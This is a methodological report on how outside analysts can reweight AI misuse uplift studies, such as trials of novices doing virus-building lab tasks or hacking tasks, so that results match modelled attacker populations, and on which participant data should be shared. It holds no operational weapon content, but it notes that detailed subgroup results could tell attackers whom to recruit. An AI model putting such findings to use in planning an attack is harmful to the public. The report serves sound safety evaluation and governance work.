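# What participant data outsiders need to reweight AI uplift studies

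## What is an uplift study, and why would an outsider want to reweight one?

In an uplift study, researchers give some volunteers access to an AI model, withhold it from the others, and score how well both groups perform a task. The uplift is the difference that access makes, often stated as a difference in success rates. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 25% succeed with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Such experiments exist in medicine, software engineering and education, but this report covers the ones about misuse. In these, researchers want to know whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they set tasks that resemble parts of that work.

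*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports, from interviews with 16 experts who have experience running uplift studies, that researchers who want to model malicious actors have to use students, professionals or domain specialists, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. The result therefore describes the people who signed up. An analyst who wants to know the uplift for some other group, the target population, has to extend the result to that group. For misuse studies, the target population is a modelled set of attackers, meaning an assumption about who might attempt the crime and what they already know. One way to extend the result is reweighting, which means counting some participants more and others less until the make-up of the sample matches that of the target population.

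### From recruitment to result

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) documents one trial in unusual detail. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, advertised for participants at local universities, on social media and recruitment platforms, and at community events. Applicants had to be adults, be free for the whole study, be able to follow written safety instructions in English, and have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. The group enrolled 153 people, who gave written consent and received hourly pay, with a bonus for finishing. All took safety training and a four-hour course in using language models before anyone learned who would get the models.

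An independent statistician then assigned participants at random, 77 to AI plus internet and 76 to internet only. Each group is called an arm, and the group without AI is the control arm. Because assignment is random, the arms should be similar in skill, motivation and everything else, including traits nobody measured. A difference in results too large to be chance is therefore due to the AI model.

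For eight weeks, the participants attended four-hour sessions and worked without instruction on five laboratory tasks that together model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site blocked AI tools on the control arm's devices and network. Two coordinators collected the finished samples, and the staff who scored them did not know which arm a sample came from. The researchers then compared the arms' success rates and found no significant difference on the main outcome.

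The team also collected facts about the participants, such as their education, field of study, and earlier experience with biology and AI. These characteristics are called covariates. The participant records are a dataset with one row per person, giving that person's covariates, arm and outcome, with names removed. The data holder is whoever keeps those records.

Other studies depart from this pattern in ways that change what "uplift" means. Many involve no laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights in which non-experts wrote attack plans and specialists graded them without knowing who had used the model. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes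 a small planning exercise in which the comparison group had another company's AI model, Kimi K3, so the developer measured what its own model added beyond a model people could already use.

### Who runs the studies, and which decisions rest on them

Amazon and Reflection are developers testing their own products. Governments take part too. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a trial on hacking tasks with 157 participants, which Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Independent organisations, such as Active Site, are a third group. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Seven dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse by an attacker.

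Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to put on it. Many large developers have published safety policies that promise stronger protections or a restricted release if a model crosses some threshold of dangerous capability, and an uplift study is one way to find out whether it has. Reflection ran its exercise to help judge how much risk releasing Beam would add, and Gupta and colleagues write that their findings informed Amazon's choices about mitigation and deployment. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require public reporting of safety evaluations, but none of these laws specifically requires an uplift study.

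### A worked example

Suppose a trial records one covariate, whether the participant has any laboratory experience. In this invented example, 5% of people without experience succeed with the internet alone and 10% succeed with AI, an uplift of 5 percentage points. Among people with experience, the rates are 20% and 45%, an uplift of 25 points.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
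| No laboratory experience | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Some laboratory experience | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Study sample (80% without experience, 20% with) | 8% | 17% | 9 points |
| Modelled attackers (30% without experience, 70% with) | 15.5% | 34.5% | 19 points |

Beginners are easier to recruit, so they make up 80% of the sample. The study's overall uplift is therefore 80% of 5 plus 20% of 25, or 9 points. An analyst who believes that only 30% of plausible attackers would lack laboratory experience would instead calculate 30% of 5 plus 70% of 25, or 19 points. The participants' results are the same in both calculations, but the second counts each experienced participant three and a half times and each inexperienced one a little over a third of a time. A developer whose policy called for stronger safeguards at 15 points would add them based on the second figure but not the first.

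The gap arises because laboratory experience is an effect modifier, a covariate with which the size of the uplift changes. If experience raised success rates by the same amount in both arms, the uplift would be the same for everyone and reweighting would not change it. How much experience seems to matter also depends on whether the analyst expresses the uplift as a difference or a ratio. AI access multiplies the success rate by 2 for the inexperienced and by 2.25 for the experienced, so someone who compared only these ratios might conclude that experience hardly mattered.

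There are reasons to expect this pattern, but it can't be taken for granted. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask a model more precise questions and judge its answers. They want evaluators to report uplift separately by user group and level of expertise. The RAND hacking trial points weakly the other way. Its estimated uplift on the easiest task was larger for novices than for technical participants, so an analyst concerned with skilled attackers would get a lower figure after reweighting, though most of the study's estimates were not statistically significant.

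Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem for years, because patients in clinical trials often differ from the patients doctors later treat. They call the task transportability, or generalisability. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) explains that weighting addresses differences between the study and the target population in the distribution of effect modifiers, the traits that change the size of an effect. Reweighting assumes that the recorded covariates capture every relevant difference between the two groups, so it can't correct for an unrecorded trait that changes the uplift. It also assumes that the sample includes people like those in the target population, because weighting can't supply data on kinds of people the study never recruited.

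### Why outsiders would redo the calculation

The data holder could do this calculation and publish the answer, but the answer depends on the 30% and the 70%, and analysts disagree on such figures. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies as of April 2026. For CBRN weapons, G42 described an individual with only introductory biology experience. Anthropic described people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and, for a more serious class of threats, moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Microsoft's policy covered people with a general science education and experts with doctorates. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all. An analyst who starts from G42's description would put most of the weight on near-beginners,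 while one who starts from Anthropic's would shift it towards graduates.

The studies also differ in whom they call a novice. Active Site allowed at most two weeks of hands-on work in certain techniques. Amazon required its biology participants to have completed at least one relevant college course, and accepted people partway through a biology degree. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based tasks, recruited people with little to no experience of complex biological experiments. Convenience also affects who is sampled. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, warns that some organisations may test their own staff, and that an AI company's employees may be more technically sophisticated than many relevant attackers. Two headline figures for "novices" can therefore describe rather different people, and an outside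 analyst (someone who neither ran the study nor works for the data holder) may want to make the figures comparable.

Assumptions about attackers also go out of date, because new intelligence or a new case can change the view of who is likely to attack, and because the public is getting better at using AI. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people fail to distinguish between how well users do with a model today and how well they would do a few years after its launch, once they had learned to use it. An analyst with the participant records could get a first, rough idea of that later performance by giving more weight to the practised AI users in the sample.

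Whoever holds the data is also the only one who can choose the target population, and in the worked example that choice alone moves the uplift from 9 points to 19. A developer that wants to release a model has an interest in the lower number, while a group that campaigns or raises money on the danger of AI might prefer the higher one. Nothing published about the Amazon or Reflection studies suggests that either company skewed its result, but readers can't check. Studies also vary in how independent they are of developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the Active Site trial and had a seat on its advisory board, although Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design.

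Reanalysing a trial can change how people interpret it even when nobody doubts the original analysis. In November 2026 researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, none of them an author of the original paper, re-examined the Active Site participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. By the original coding, 56 people in the AI arm had chosen suitable materials for one of the tasks before the hands-on part. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) counted 29 who started that part with a workable approach. Some of the failures that looked like a lack of manual skill may therefore have come from the models' bad advice. The researchers reassessed outcomes and did not reweight the sample, but they still needed information about individual participants, as reweighting does.

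Running a new trial for each population would be more conclusive than reweighting an old one, but it is seldom practical. METR, a nonprofit evaluator involved in the Active Site trial, says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. According to METR, most of the cost is fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there, but that does not help someone who needs different participants. Teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, and actual attackers will not take part. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed considered reweighting a useful repair after the fact, mainly for samples that had become unbalanced or lost members, but not a substitute for good design.

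To get from 9 points to 19, an outsider needs more than the headline result. They have to know how people with and without laboratory experience did in each arm. If the modelled attackers also differ from the sample in education, AI practice and age, the outsider needs results for combinations of those traits. In a study of 150 people, some combinations will fit a single participant, whom a classmate or colleague might recognise. The same breakdown shows which kinds of people gain most from the model, and a group planning an attack could use that to decide whom to recruit. Every covariate that improves the reweighting also increases both risks.

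## What does the reweighting calculation need, and in what form?

The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the laboratory-experience example came from a trial with 100 people in each arm, 80 with no experience and 20 with some. With AI, 8 of the 80 and 9 of the 20 succeeded. With the internet alone, 4 of the 80 and 4 of the 20 did.

### From weights to a standard error

The analyst first sorts the participants by covariate pattern, meaning one combination of covariate values, such as "some laboratory experience, no degree, daily AI user". Statisticians write the pattern as x. A single yes/no covariate gives only two patterns. Every participant with pattern x then gets the weight

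w(x) = p*(x) / p(x)

where p(x) is the pattern's share of the trial and p*(x) is its share of the target population. For the modelled attackers of the example, 70% of whom have experience, this gives 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, for each experienced participant and 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, for each inexperienced one.

The analyst next calculates a weighted success rate for each arm by adding up the weights of the people who succeeded and dividing by the total weight of everyone in the arm. For the AI arm, this is (8 × 0.375 + 9 × 3.5) / (80 × 0.375 + 20 × 3.5) = 34.5/100, or 34.5%. The same calculation gives 15.5% for the control arm, so the reweighted uplift is 19 percentage points. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2020), in *Equivalence of entropy balancing and the method of moments*, present this weighted mean as the core of a method for comparing two drugs that no trial has tested against each other.

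The earlier method, which averaged the two groups' uplifts weighted by their shares of the attackers, gave the same 19 points. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, show that this works for differences in success rates because the difference for a whole population is the average of the differences in its parts, weighted by their shares of the population. The two methods agree exactly if the arms have the same make-up. In a small trial the arms will differ a little by chance, and the analyst can calculate p(x) separately for each arm so that both arms match the target.

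The last step is to calculate the standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the trial. For each arm and pattern, the analyst computes p*(x)² × r(1 − r)/n, where r is the success rate and n is the number of people, then adds the results and takes the square root. With the study's own mix of participants, the standard error is about 4.4 points, and a rough 95% interval for the uplift of 9 points runs from just above 0 to about 18. With the attackers' mix, the estimate depends mostly on the 20 experienced people in each arm, so the standard error rises to 10.1 points and the interval around the uplift of 19 points runs from about −1 to 39.

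Analysts often express this loss as an effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 39 per arm, so 100 unequally weighted people provide about as much information as 39 equally weighted ones. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025), a guide to combining trials with routine medical data, recommends using this measure to check whether the trial and the target overlap too little. If they do, the analyst can narrow the target or limit how far they extrapolate the result.

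If p(x) is zero, the weight is undefined. *Generalizing Couple-Randomized Trials Under Limited Overlap and Missing Partner Linkage* (2026) uses the standard statistical term, positivity, for the requirement that p(x) be greater than zero. Active Site's limit on laboratory experience excluded trained virologists, so their p(x) is zero, and an analyst who wants a figure for them has to extrapolate with a model or find another trial.

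### The inputs

To do all this, an outsider needs the following for every participant, or counts from which they can reconstruct it:

- the covariates, measured before anyone had access to AI
- the arm to which the researchers assigned the person
- the outcome
- whether the person dropped out, and if possible when

They also need the definitions. "Some laboratory experience" is no use to an analyst who can't tell whether a school practical counts.

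Covariates need to be measured before participants get access to AI, because access can change them. Suppose a study measured skill with language models only at the end. The skilled group in the AI arm would include people who learned during the study, while the skilled group in the control arm would include only people who arrived skilled. Comparing these groups would mix the model's effect with differences between the people, which random assignment was meant to prevent. For the same reason, someone assigned to the AI arm who never opened the model still counts as part of that arm.

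Dropout is easy to overlook because a paper may report success rates only for those who finished. *Target Aggregate Data Adjustment Method for Transportability Analysis* (Yan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) corrects for it with a second weight, the inverse of a participant's estimated chance of staying in the study, which is multiplied by the weight that adjusts for the target population. If 5 of the 20 experienced people in the AI arm leave, each of the 15 who stay counts as 20/15, or 1.33, people before the target population adjustment. This assumes that those who left would have done about as well as those who stayed with the same covariates, which may be wrong, particularly if people quit because they were failing. But an outsider who receives data only on finishers can't make the correction or see whether more people left one arm than the other.

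Nobody yet knows all the covariates that matter. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that uplift could depend on many user characteristics in ways researchers do not fully understand. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says a truly representative sample is probably impossible for this kind of study, and recommends recording individual-level demographics as fully as ethics review allows.

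The remaining input is p*(x), the make-up of the target population. Phillippo and colleagues describe the usual case in medicine, where a drug company has the patient records from its own trial but only published averages from a competitor's, and reweights its own patients to resemble the competitor's. In misuse research, by contrast, outside analysts specify the target population themselves, in as much detail as they like, but do not have the trial records. Much of the statistical work on "limited data" therefore deals with a shortage of data on the target population, a problem these analysts do not have.

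One advantage of stipulating the target population's characteristics is that they have no sampling error. A medical target is usually estimated from a sample, and ignoring the error in that estimate makes the results look too precise. Josey, Berkowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Transporting Experimental Results with Entropy Balancing*, simulated a trial of 1,000 people and a target sample of 500. When they treated the target sample's averages as exact, the 95% intervals from their preferred method contained the true population effect only 62% of the time. An analyst who stipulates that 70% of attackers have laboratory experience avoids this problem. The 70% may still be wrong, but the analyst can deal with that by repeating the calculation with other figures.

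### Why predictors of success matter too

One could shorten the list of covariates by keeping only those that change how much the model helps and dropping those that only predict who will succeed. Whether this works depends on how one measures that help.

The odds of success are the number of successes per failure. Suppose AI access doubles everyone's odds, an odds ratio of 2. Someone with a 5% chance of success has odds of 5 to 95. Doubling them gives 10 to 95, or a 9.5% chance, so AI access adds 4.5 percentage points. Someone with a 40% chance has odds of 40 to 60, which become 80 to 60, or a 57.1% chance, a gain of 17.1 points.

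A trait that makes people better at the task but doesn't affect how well they use the model still changes the uplift in percentage points. Researchers can easily miss this because they usually analyse yes/no outcomes with logistic regression, which works in odds. They might find no interaction between AI access and laboratory experience and report that AI helped everyone equally, which is correct on the odds scale. An outsider who wanted the percentage-point uplift for skilled attackers would still need to know which participants had laboratory experience.

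Colnet and colleagues give a real medical example, using a ratio of risks rather than odds. A treatment for high blood pressure cut the risk of stroke to 0.6 times its previous level in both lower-risk and higher-risk patients, but it prevented about 6 strokes per 1,000 people in the lower-risk group and 80 per 1,000 in the higher-risk group. Colnet and colleagues still argue that differences are the easiest measure to carry over to a new population, because the analyst has to adjust only for covariates that change the difference, while other measures generally require adjusting for all covariates that predict the outcome. That advantage may be small for success rates. A rate near 0 or 100% leaves little room for the effect to be the same number of percentage points in every group, so strong predictors of success will often change the difference too.

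Odds ratios for subgroups also do not average to the overall odds ratio. In an invented population that Colnet and colleagues use, a treatment multiplies the odds of the outcome by about 6 in each of two groups but by only 3.9 in the two groups combined. The differences in outcome rates are 40 percentage points in the smaller group and 2.9 in the larger, and their average, weighted by group size, is exactly the overall difference of 6.3. If a study releases only odds ratios for its subgroups, outsiders therefore also need success rates to calculate the uplift in percentage points.

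The scale also affects what the analyst has to assume about attackers. Josey and colleagues show that reweighting only requires AI to add the same number of percentage points to the success rates of attackers and participants with the same covariate pattern. The two groups' success rates can differ, which helps because a determined attacker may work harder than a paid volunteer. But if the odds ratio stays constant instead, higher motivation raises the starting rate and so changes the number of points AI adds, and reweighting on recorded covariates will not correct for this.

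### Six forms of release

A data holder can release these inputs in more or less detail. The table runs from the most detailed form to the least.

| Form of release | What it contains | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Participant records | One row per person, with covariates, arm and outcome | Reweight on any recorded covariates, with standard errors |
| Full cross-tabulation | Participants and successes in each arm for every combination of covariates | The same, if the covariates are categories and the outcome is yes/no |
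| Subgroup effects | The uplift for each value of one covariate at a time | Reweight on one covariate; on several, only with a model |
| Regression coefficients | A fitted formula linking covariates, AI access and success | Predict the uplift for any pattern, if the formula is right |
| One-way tables | The share of participants with each characteristic | See how the sample differs from the target |
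| A single average | The uplift for the whole sample | Apply it elsewhere only by assuming that the target's average is the same |

A full cross-tabulation contains the same information as the participant records. Suppose one cell shows 7 people in the AI arm with a certain pattern, of whom 3 succeeded. An analyst can write three rows with that pattern, that arm and a success, and four more with a failure. Doing this for every cell recovers the participant records, except for the order of the rows, which carries no information, so any statistic that can be calculated from the records can also be calculated from the table. The table is therefore no safer to release than the records, since a cell with one participant describes that person as fully as a row does.

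A table of every combination of covariates would also not condense the data much. Six covariates with three values each make 729 combinations, or 1,458 cells in a trial with two arms. Hong and colleagues had 153 participants, who could fill at most 153 of those cells, so at least 1,305 would be empty.

A table of counts is not equivalent to the individual records if a covariate such as exact age is grouped into ranges instead of having a column for every value. The equivalence also fails when a study has several outcomes and the data holder publishes a separate table for each. For Active Site's five tasks, five tables would give the number of people who completed each task but not show whether they were the same people. A single table would need to distinguish 32 combinations of success and failure to preserve that information. It would also need a separate entry for dropouts. A data holder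 who leaves out covariates or merges categories, for example by replacing five levels of education with two, also releases less information than the records contain.

Medical papers commonly publish subgroup effects, which here would be the uplift for people with and without laboratory experience, then separately for people with and without a degree, and so on. These are enough to reweight on one covariate if the analyst is willing to leave the mix of the other covariates within each group as it was in the trial. The calculation from 9 points to 19 needed only subgroup effects.

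Regression coefficients can be even more compact. Josey and colleagues describe a version that fits a linear formula in each arm, subtracts one set of coefficients from the other, and multiplies the differences by the target's averages. This method had the smallest errors of those they compared in most of their simulations. When the true relationship was not linear, its estimate was off by about 1.4, compared with a true effect of 8.9. Coefficients also produce estimates for patterns that no participant had, without any sign that these are extrapolations, so a data holder who publishes coefficients should say which patterns the trial contained. An outsider would also need the covariances of the coefficients to calculate a standard error.

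The usual "baseline characteristics" table near the start of a paper is a one-way table. It shows one covariate at a time and doesn't include outcomes. An outsider can learn from it, for example, that only a fifth of the sample had laboratory experience, but not how outcomes differed between participants with and without that experience.

### Two trials with the same subgroup table

Subgroup effects reported for one covariate at a time don't determine the effect for each combination of covariates, however many covariates are reported. The two hypothetical trials below show this with two traits, laboratory experience and regular use of AI, which split each sample into four equal groups.

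| Uplift in points | Both traits | Laboratory experience only | Regular AI use only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial B | 30 | 10 | 10 | −10 |

Among people with laboratory experience, the uplift is 20 points in both trials (the average of 40 and 0 in trial A, and of 30 and 10 in trial B). Among people without it, the uplift is 0 in both (the average of 0 and 0 in trial A, and of 10 and −10 in trial B). Splitting participants by AI use gives the same results, 20 with and 0 without, and the overall uplift is 10 in each trial. The two trials therefore have identical subgroup tables, but the uplift for attackers with both traits is 40 points in trial A and 30 in trial B.

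The same problem arises with any four effects. If you subtract some amount from "both" and "neither" and add the same amount to the two groups in the middle, every subgroup average stays the same, so you can't work out that amount from one-way results. A bigger sample doesn't help, because the problem isn't caused by chance.

Publishing success rates for each arm still leaves a wide range of possible answers. Suppose the tables for these trials show that 20% of every subgroup succeeded in the control arm, while in the AI arm 40% of those with a given trait succeeded and 20% of those without it. The uplift for people with both traits could then be anything from 0 to 80 points. *Generalizing Couple-Randomized Trials* calls such quantities partially identified, meaning that the data confine them to a range and more data of the same kind will not narrow it to a single value. The ends of this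 range require odd results, in which people with one trait do worse than people with neither. An analyst who assumes that neither trait lowers anyone's chance of success can narrow the range to between 20 and 40 points, but a developer with a threshold at 30 still would not know whether the model was above or below it.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on the target. If 70% of attackers have each trait and the two traits are unrelated, 49% have both, 21% have only the first, 21% have only the second and 9% have neither. The reweighted uplift is then 19.6 points in trial A and 18.0 in trial B. This 1.6-point gap is small compared with the standard errors of most uplift studies. The gap disappears if the analyst changes the share of one trait and leaves the other at 50% within each group. It is widest when the attacker is defined by a combination of traits, as in some developers' safety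 policies.

In this case, outsiders can distinguish 40 from 30 with a table that counts participants and successes for each combination of the two traits, which makes four groups in each arm. This table is much smaller than a full cross-tabulation of everything the study recorded, but the data holder has to know which pair of traits outsiders will ask about.

### Moment matching and entropy balancing

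Even when an analyst has the full records, 150 participants are too few to cover most patterns of six covariates, so p(x), the denominator of p*(x)/p(x), is zero for those patterns. Moment matching avoids this problem by finding weights that make the sample's averages equal the target's, without having to reproduce the share of every pattern. A moment is an average of a covariate or of something calculated from it, such as its square, which captures how spread out the values are.

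The weights take the form exp(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …), with one coefficient for each covariate, and a computer adjusts the coefficients until the averages agree. With one yes/no covariate, this reproduces the weights of 3.5 and 0.375 exactly. With two, the result also depends on how the traits combine. In the four equal groups above, setting a target of 70% for each trait yields a weighted sample in which 49% have both, because the traits were unrelated in the trial and the method keeps them unrelated. If the analyst believes that attackers who know laboratory work mostly use AI as well, so that 65% have both traits, they have to add that share as a third average to match. In trial A, this raises the uplift from 19.6 points to 26, while the share with each trait stays at 70%.

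Entropy balancing picks the set of weights that matches the chosen averages while staying as close as possible to weighting everyone equally, as measured by entropy. Phillippo and colleagues proved that entropy balancing and moment matching, in their standard forms, produce identical weights, although researchers had expected entropy balancing to give smaller standard errors. Josey and colleagues use a variant that matches each arm to the target separately, and it had equal or smaller errors than ordinary moment matching in nearly all their simulations.

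All these versions of both methods use the target's averages and the trial's participant records, so their performance indicates what an outsider could do with the records. Tikhonovsky, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Methods for Transporting Trial Treatment Effects to Target Real-World Populations*, tested them on a 406-participant trial of a web-based treatment for substance use. They obtained an odds ratio of 1.32 using individual data on the target population. With only the target's summary figures, moment matching gave 1.31, weighting to simulated individuals gave 1.28, and post-stratification, which averages results across groups of participants, gave 1.46. The agreement is encouraging, but the interval around the 1.32 ran from 0.76 to 2.28, so the trial was too small to show whether the treatment worked in the target population.

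Josey and colleagues compared six methods in a simulation where the true effect was −0.1. When they withheld one effect modifier, all six estimates were off by about 0.2 or more. They also simulated trials of 200 people, larger than many uplift studies, with a target sample of 500. Their variant produced usable weights in only 49% of runs when the trial and the target overlapped poorly, and in 64% when they added covariates that had no effect on the outcome. Matching on everything the study recorded is therefore unwise, even if the data holder releases it all.

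Their real application shows that two analysts with the same records and the same target population could have reported rather different estimates, depending on the weighting method. They reweighted a trial of intensive blood pressure treatment to resemble American adults with diabetes. The trial itself had found a rise of 0.59 percentage points in deaths within four years. Weighting by each patient's estimated chance of being in the trial changed this to a fall of 1.35 points, while entropy balancing gave a fall of 0.04 points. Every interval included zero, so the results do not contradict one another.

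### Methods that start from published trial results

A few recent methods let an outside analyst work without participant records from the trial of interest. *Causally-interpretable meta-analysis using aggregate data* (Shi, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what is needed. Its method was built for combining several trials but also works for one. The inputs are the overall effect, the subgroup effects for one covariate at a time, and the averages and standard deviations of the covariates. The analyst also supplies a formula for how the effect varies with the covariates, usually a linear one in which each covariate adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. The software then finds the coefficients that best reproduce the published subgroup effects and averages the formula over the target population.

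The analyst uses the formula in place of participants' individual records. Shi and colleagues state that a finite set of summaries can't in general identify an effect that is free to vary in any way. For trials A and B, a formula without interactions fits an effect of −10 points for people with neither trait, plus 20 points for each trait. In both trials, it predicts 30 points for attackers with both traits. That is right for trial B, where the effects add up, but 10 points too low for trial A. The analyst couldn't detect this error from the published summaries, because the formula reproduces all of them perfectly. To fit the formula, the analyst also has to know or assume how often the two traits occur together in the trial, which one-way tables don't show.

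In simulations with five trials, the method's 95% intervals contained the true effect between 93.5% and 95.9% of the time, about as often as those of methods that had the full records. With trials of 130 to 170 people each, close to the size of the larger misuse studies, coverage fell as low as 91.7% in some scenarios. But the main simulations generated outcomes from a model with no interactions between covariates, so they did not test the method on the kind of interaction that accounts for the difference between 40 and 30. Shi and colleagues also applied the method to four heart-failure trials and a target population of nearly 384,000 British patients. They estimated that the drugs would prevent 34 deaths or hospital admissions per 1,000 patients, with a range of 26 to 73 across eight groups defined by combinations of three traits. The trials had published no results for those eight groups,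 so the range depends on the formula.

The method also assumes that the data holder did not choose which subgroup effects to publish based on their results. If a developer released only the statistically significant effects, the estimate could still be sound as long as those effects covered the covariates in the formula, but its standard error would not be reliable.

Vo, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of aggregated data in causally interpretable meta-analysis by inverse weighting*, reweight a trial whose records they hold to match the published averages of another trial's participants. An institute with the records of one uplift study could use this method to estimate that study's result for the "novices" of a second study, and so compare the two studies' results for similar participants. From the second study, the estimate needs only the average of each covariate, plus the average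 of its square if the analyst also wants to match the spread. A valid standard error also needs the covariances, which describe how the covariates vary together, but papers rarely print them. Vo and colleagues estimate them from the reweighted records, which works if the weighting model is correct.

*Transportability of aggregate trial results to an external environment* (Le, Béclin and colleagues, 2024) goes further and applies the result of a trial without participant records to a third population. The method needs that trial's success rates, the number of people in each arm, and the average and variance of each covariate in each arm, but no subgroup effects. It uses another trial's records to estimate how covariates affect success, and assumes that the same relationships hold in both trials, apart from an overall shift in the baseline success rate and in the treatment effect. In a simulation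 of five trials, three of them without records, the method recovered the correct effects. It became biased when the populations overlapped poorly, the weighting model left out a term, or the outcome model ignored an interaction.

In medicine, there are often several trials of the same drug, so the assumption is reasonably likely to hold. Uplift studies differ in the model, the task and the scoring, so an analyst would have to argue, for instance, that a biology degree affects success at writing a plan in the same way as success at a laboratory bench. The analyst would also need the records from at least one study. Le and colleagues cite a survey in vascular and cognitive medicine in which about 47% of the investigators contacted did not answer a request for trial records and 28% refused, so requests may fail even where sharing is well established.

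If a study reports only a single average, the only remaining option is to assume that the ratio of success rates is the same in the study and target populations. *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials* (Shook-Sa, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) combines a published ratio with outcomes observed among treated patients in the target population, and applies the method to breast cancer using outcomes from a national registry. By the same method, if 30% of attackers with AI succeeded and AI doubled the success rate, 15 of those 30 percentage points would be due to AI. Similarly, *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) describes how analysts can make a weaker assumption about how effects carry over if they know how people in the target population do without the treatment.

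There is no registry of attackers, with or without AI, so the analyst would have to guess the missing rate. Experience suggests such guesses are inaccurate. Before the Active Site trial, its researchers planned for 18.8% of the control arm to complete the core laboratory tasks, while a panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12.0%. If AI doubled the success rate, it would add 18.8 percentage points under the first estimate and 12 under the second. Hong and colleagues report that the work proved considerably harder for novices than their experts and pilot tests had suggested.

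## Which participant characteristics should be recorded and shared?

An outside analyst can reweight only on traits that appear both in the participant records and in a description of the attackers. Most safety policies describe attackers in a phrase, but some analysts give more detail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for example, specifies its attackers' expertise, number and budget, and in some cases a time limit and a motive. They range from an amateur with several days and up to $1,000 to a crime syndicate comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million.

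Zhang, who collected the descriptions in the safety policies, proposes a common vocabulary for them. It has six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. An analyst describes an attacker by choosing a tier, or a range of tiers, for each attribute. The taxonomy covers what attackers can do but not what they want, so the last row of the table is an addition to it.

| Attacker attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | How a study can represent it |
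|---|---|---|---|
| Prior domain knowledge | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery | Measure it in volunteers |
| Technical sophistication with AI | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Makes technical breakthroughs | Mostly measure it in volunteers |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | Institution of 100 or more | Have participants work alone or in teams |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities | Choose the equipment |
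| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Set a budget |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over 6 months | Set the length of the study |
| Intent, willingness to take risks, secrecy | – | – | Role play or expert judgement |

Researchers can measure volunteers' domain knowledge and technical sophistication by recording their task-specific skill, education, AI proficiency and programming experience. They can measure reasoning ability just as well, but the taxonomy has no attribute for it.

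The study's design determines how much time, money, equipment and teamwork participants have. Chan and colleagues expect organised groups to get more practical use out of a model's information than lone actors, because groups can pool skills and infrastructure. But everyone in the Active Site trial worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, so reweighting its results cannot show how a team would have done. The data holder needs to state such conditions only once, since they were the same for everybody. Time is a partial exception, because if the records give the date of each success, an outsider can work out the uplift after 20 days, at least for tasks that were open from the start.

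The best evidence about real attackers concerns their money and time, which reweighting can't use. Zhang based the money tiers mainly on spending in forty terrorist plots in Western Europe. The time tiers are based partly on 272 terrorism cases, a quarter of which took 20 days or less to plan and a quarter 286 days or more. The knowledge tiers come from theories about how people acquire expertise, and Zhang gives no comparable count of how many attackers belong in each. Analysts therefore have only their own judgement for the traits that matter most in reweighting.

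### Which covariates earn a place

A covariate belongs in the shared data if it plausibly changes either the uplift or people's success without AI, and if an attacker model can be used to estimate how common each of its values is among attackers. The second condition is necessary because the weights can't be calculated without that frequency, p*(x).

The set of characteristics to record is deliberately broad. Effect modifiers alone are enough to estimate the uplift in percentage points, but estimating the success rate in each arm also requires any predictor of success that is related to taking part in the trial. Because people seldom know which traits modify an effect, *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) recommends adjusting for as many predictors of success as possible. Researchers can follow that advice when they record data, since an extra question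 takes little effort and puts nobody at risk while the answers stay private. They need to be more selective about what they share, to protect participants' privacy.

Statistical significance is a poor guide to which covariates to share. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) estimates that testing whether a trait changes an effect takes about four times as many participants as testing for the effect itself, so a trial that needed 150 people for its main comparison would need about 600 to test for an interaction. Most uplift studies will therefore miss real effect modifiers, and the lack of a significant interaction is no reason to withhold a covariate.

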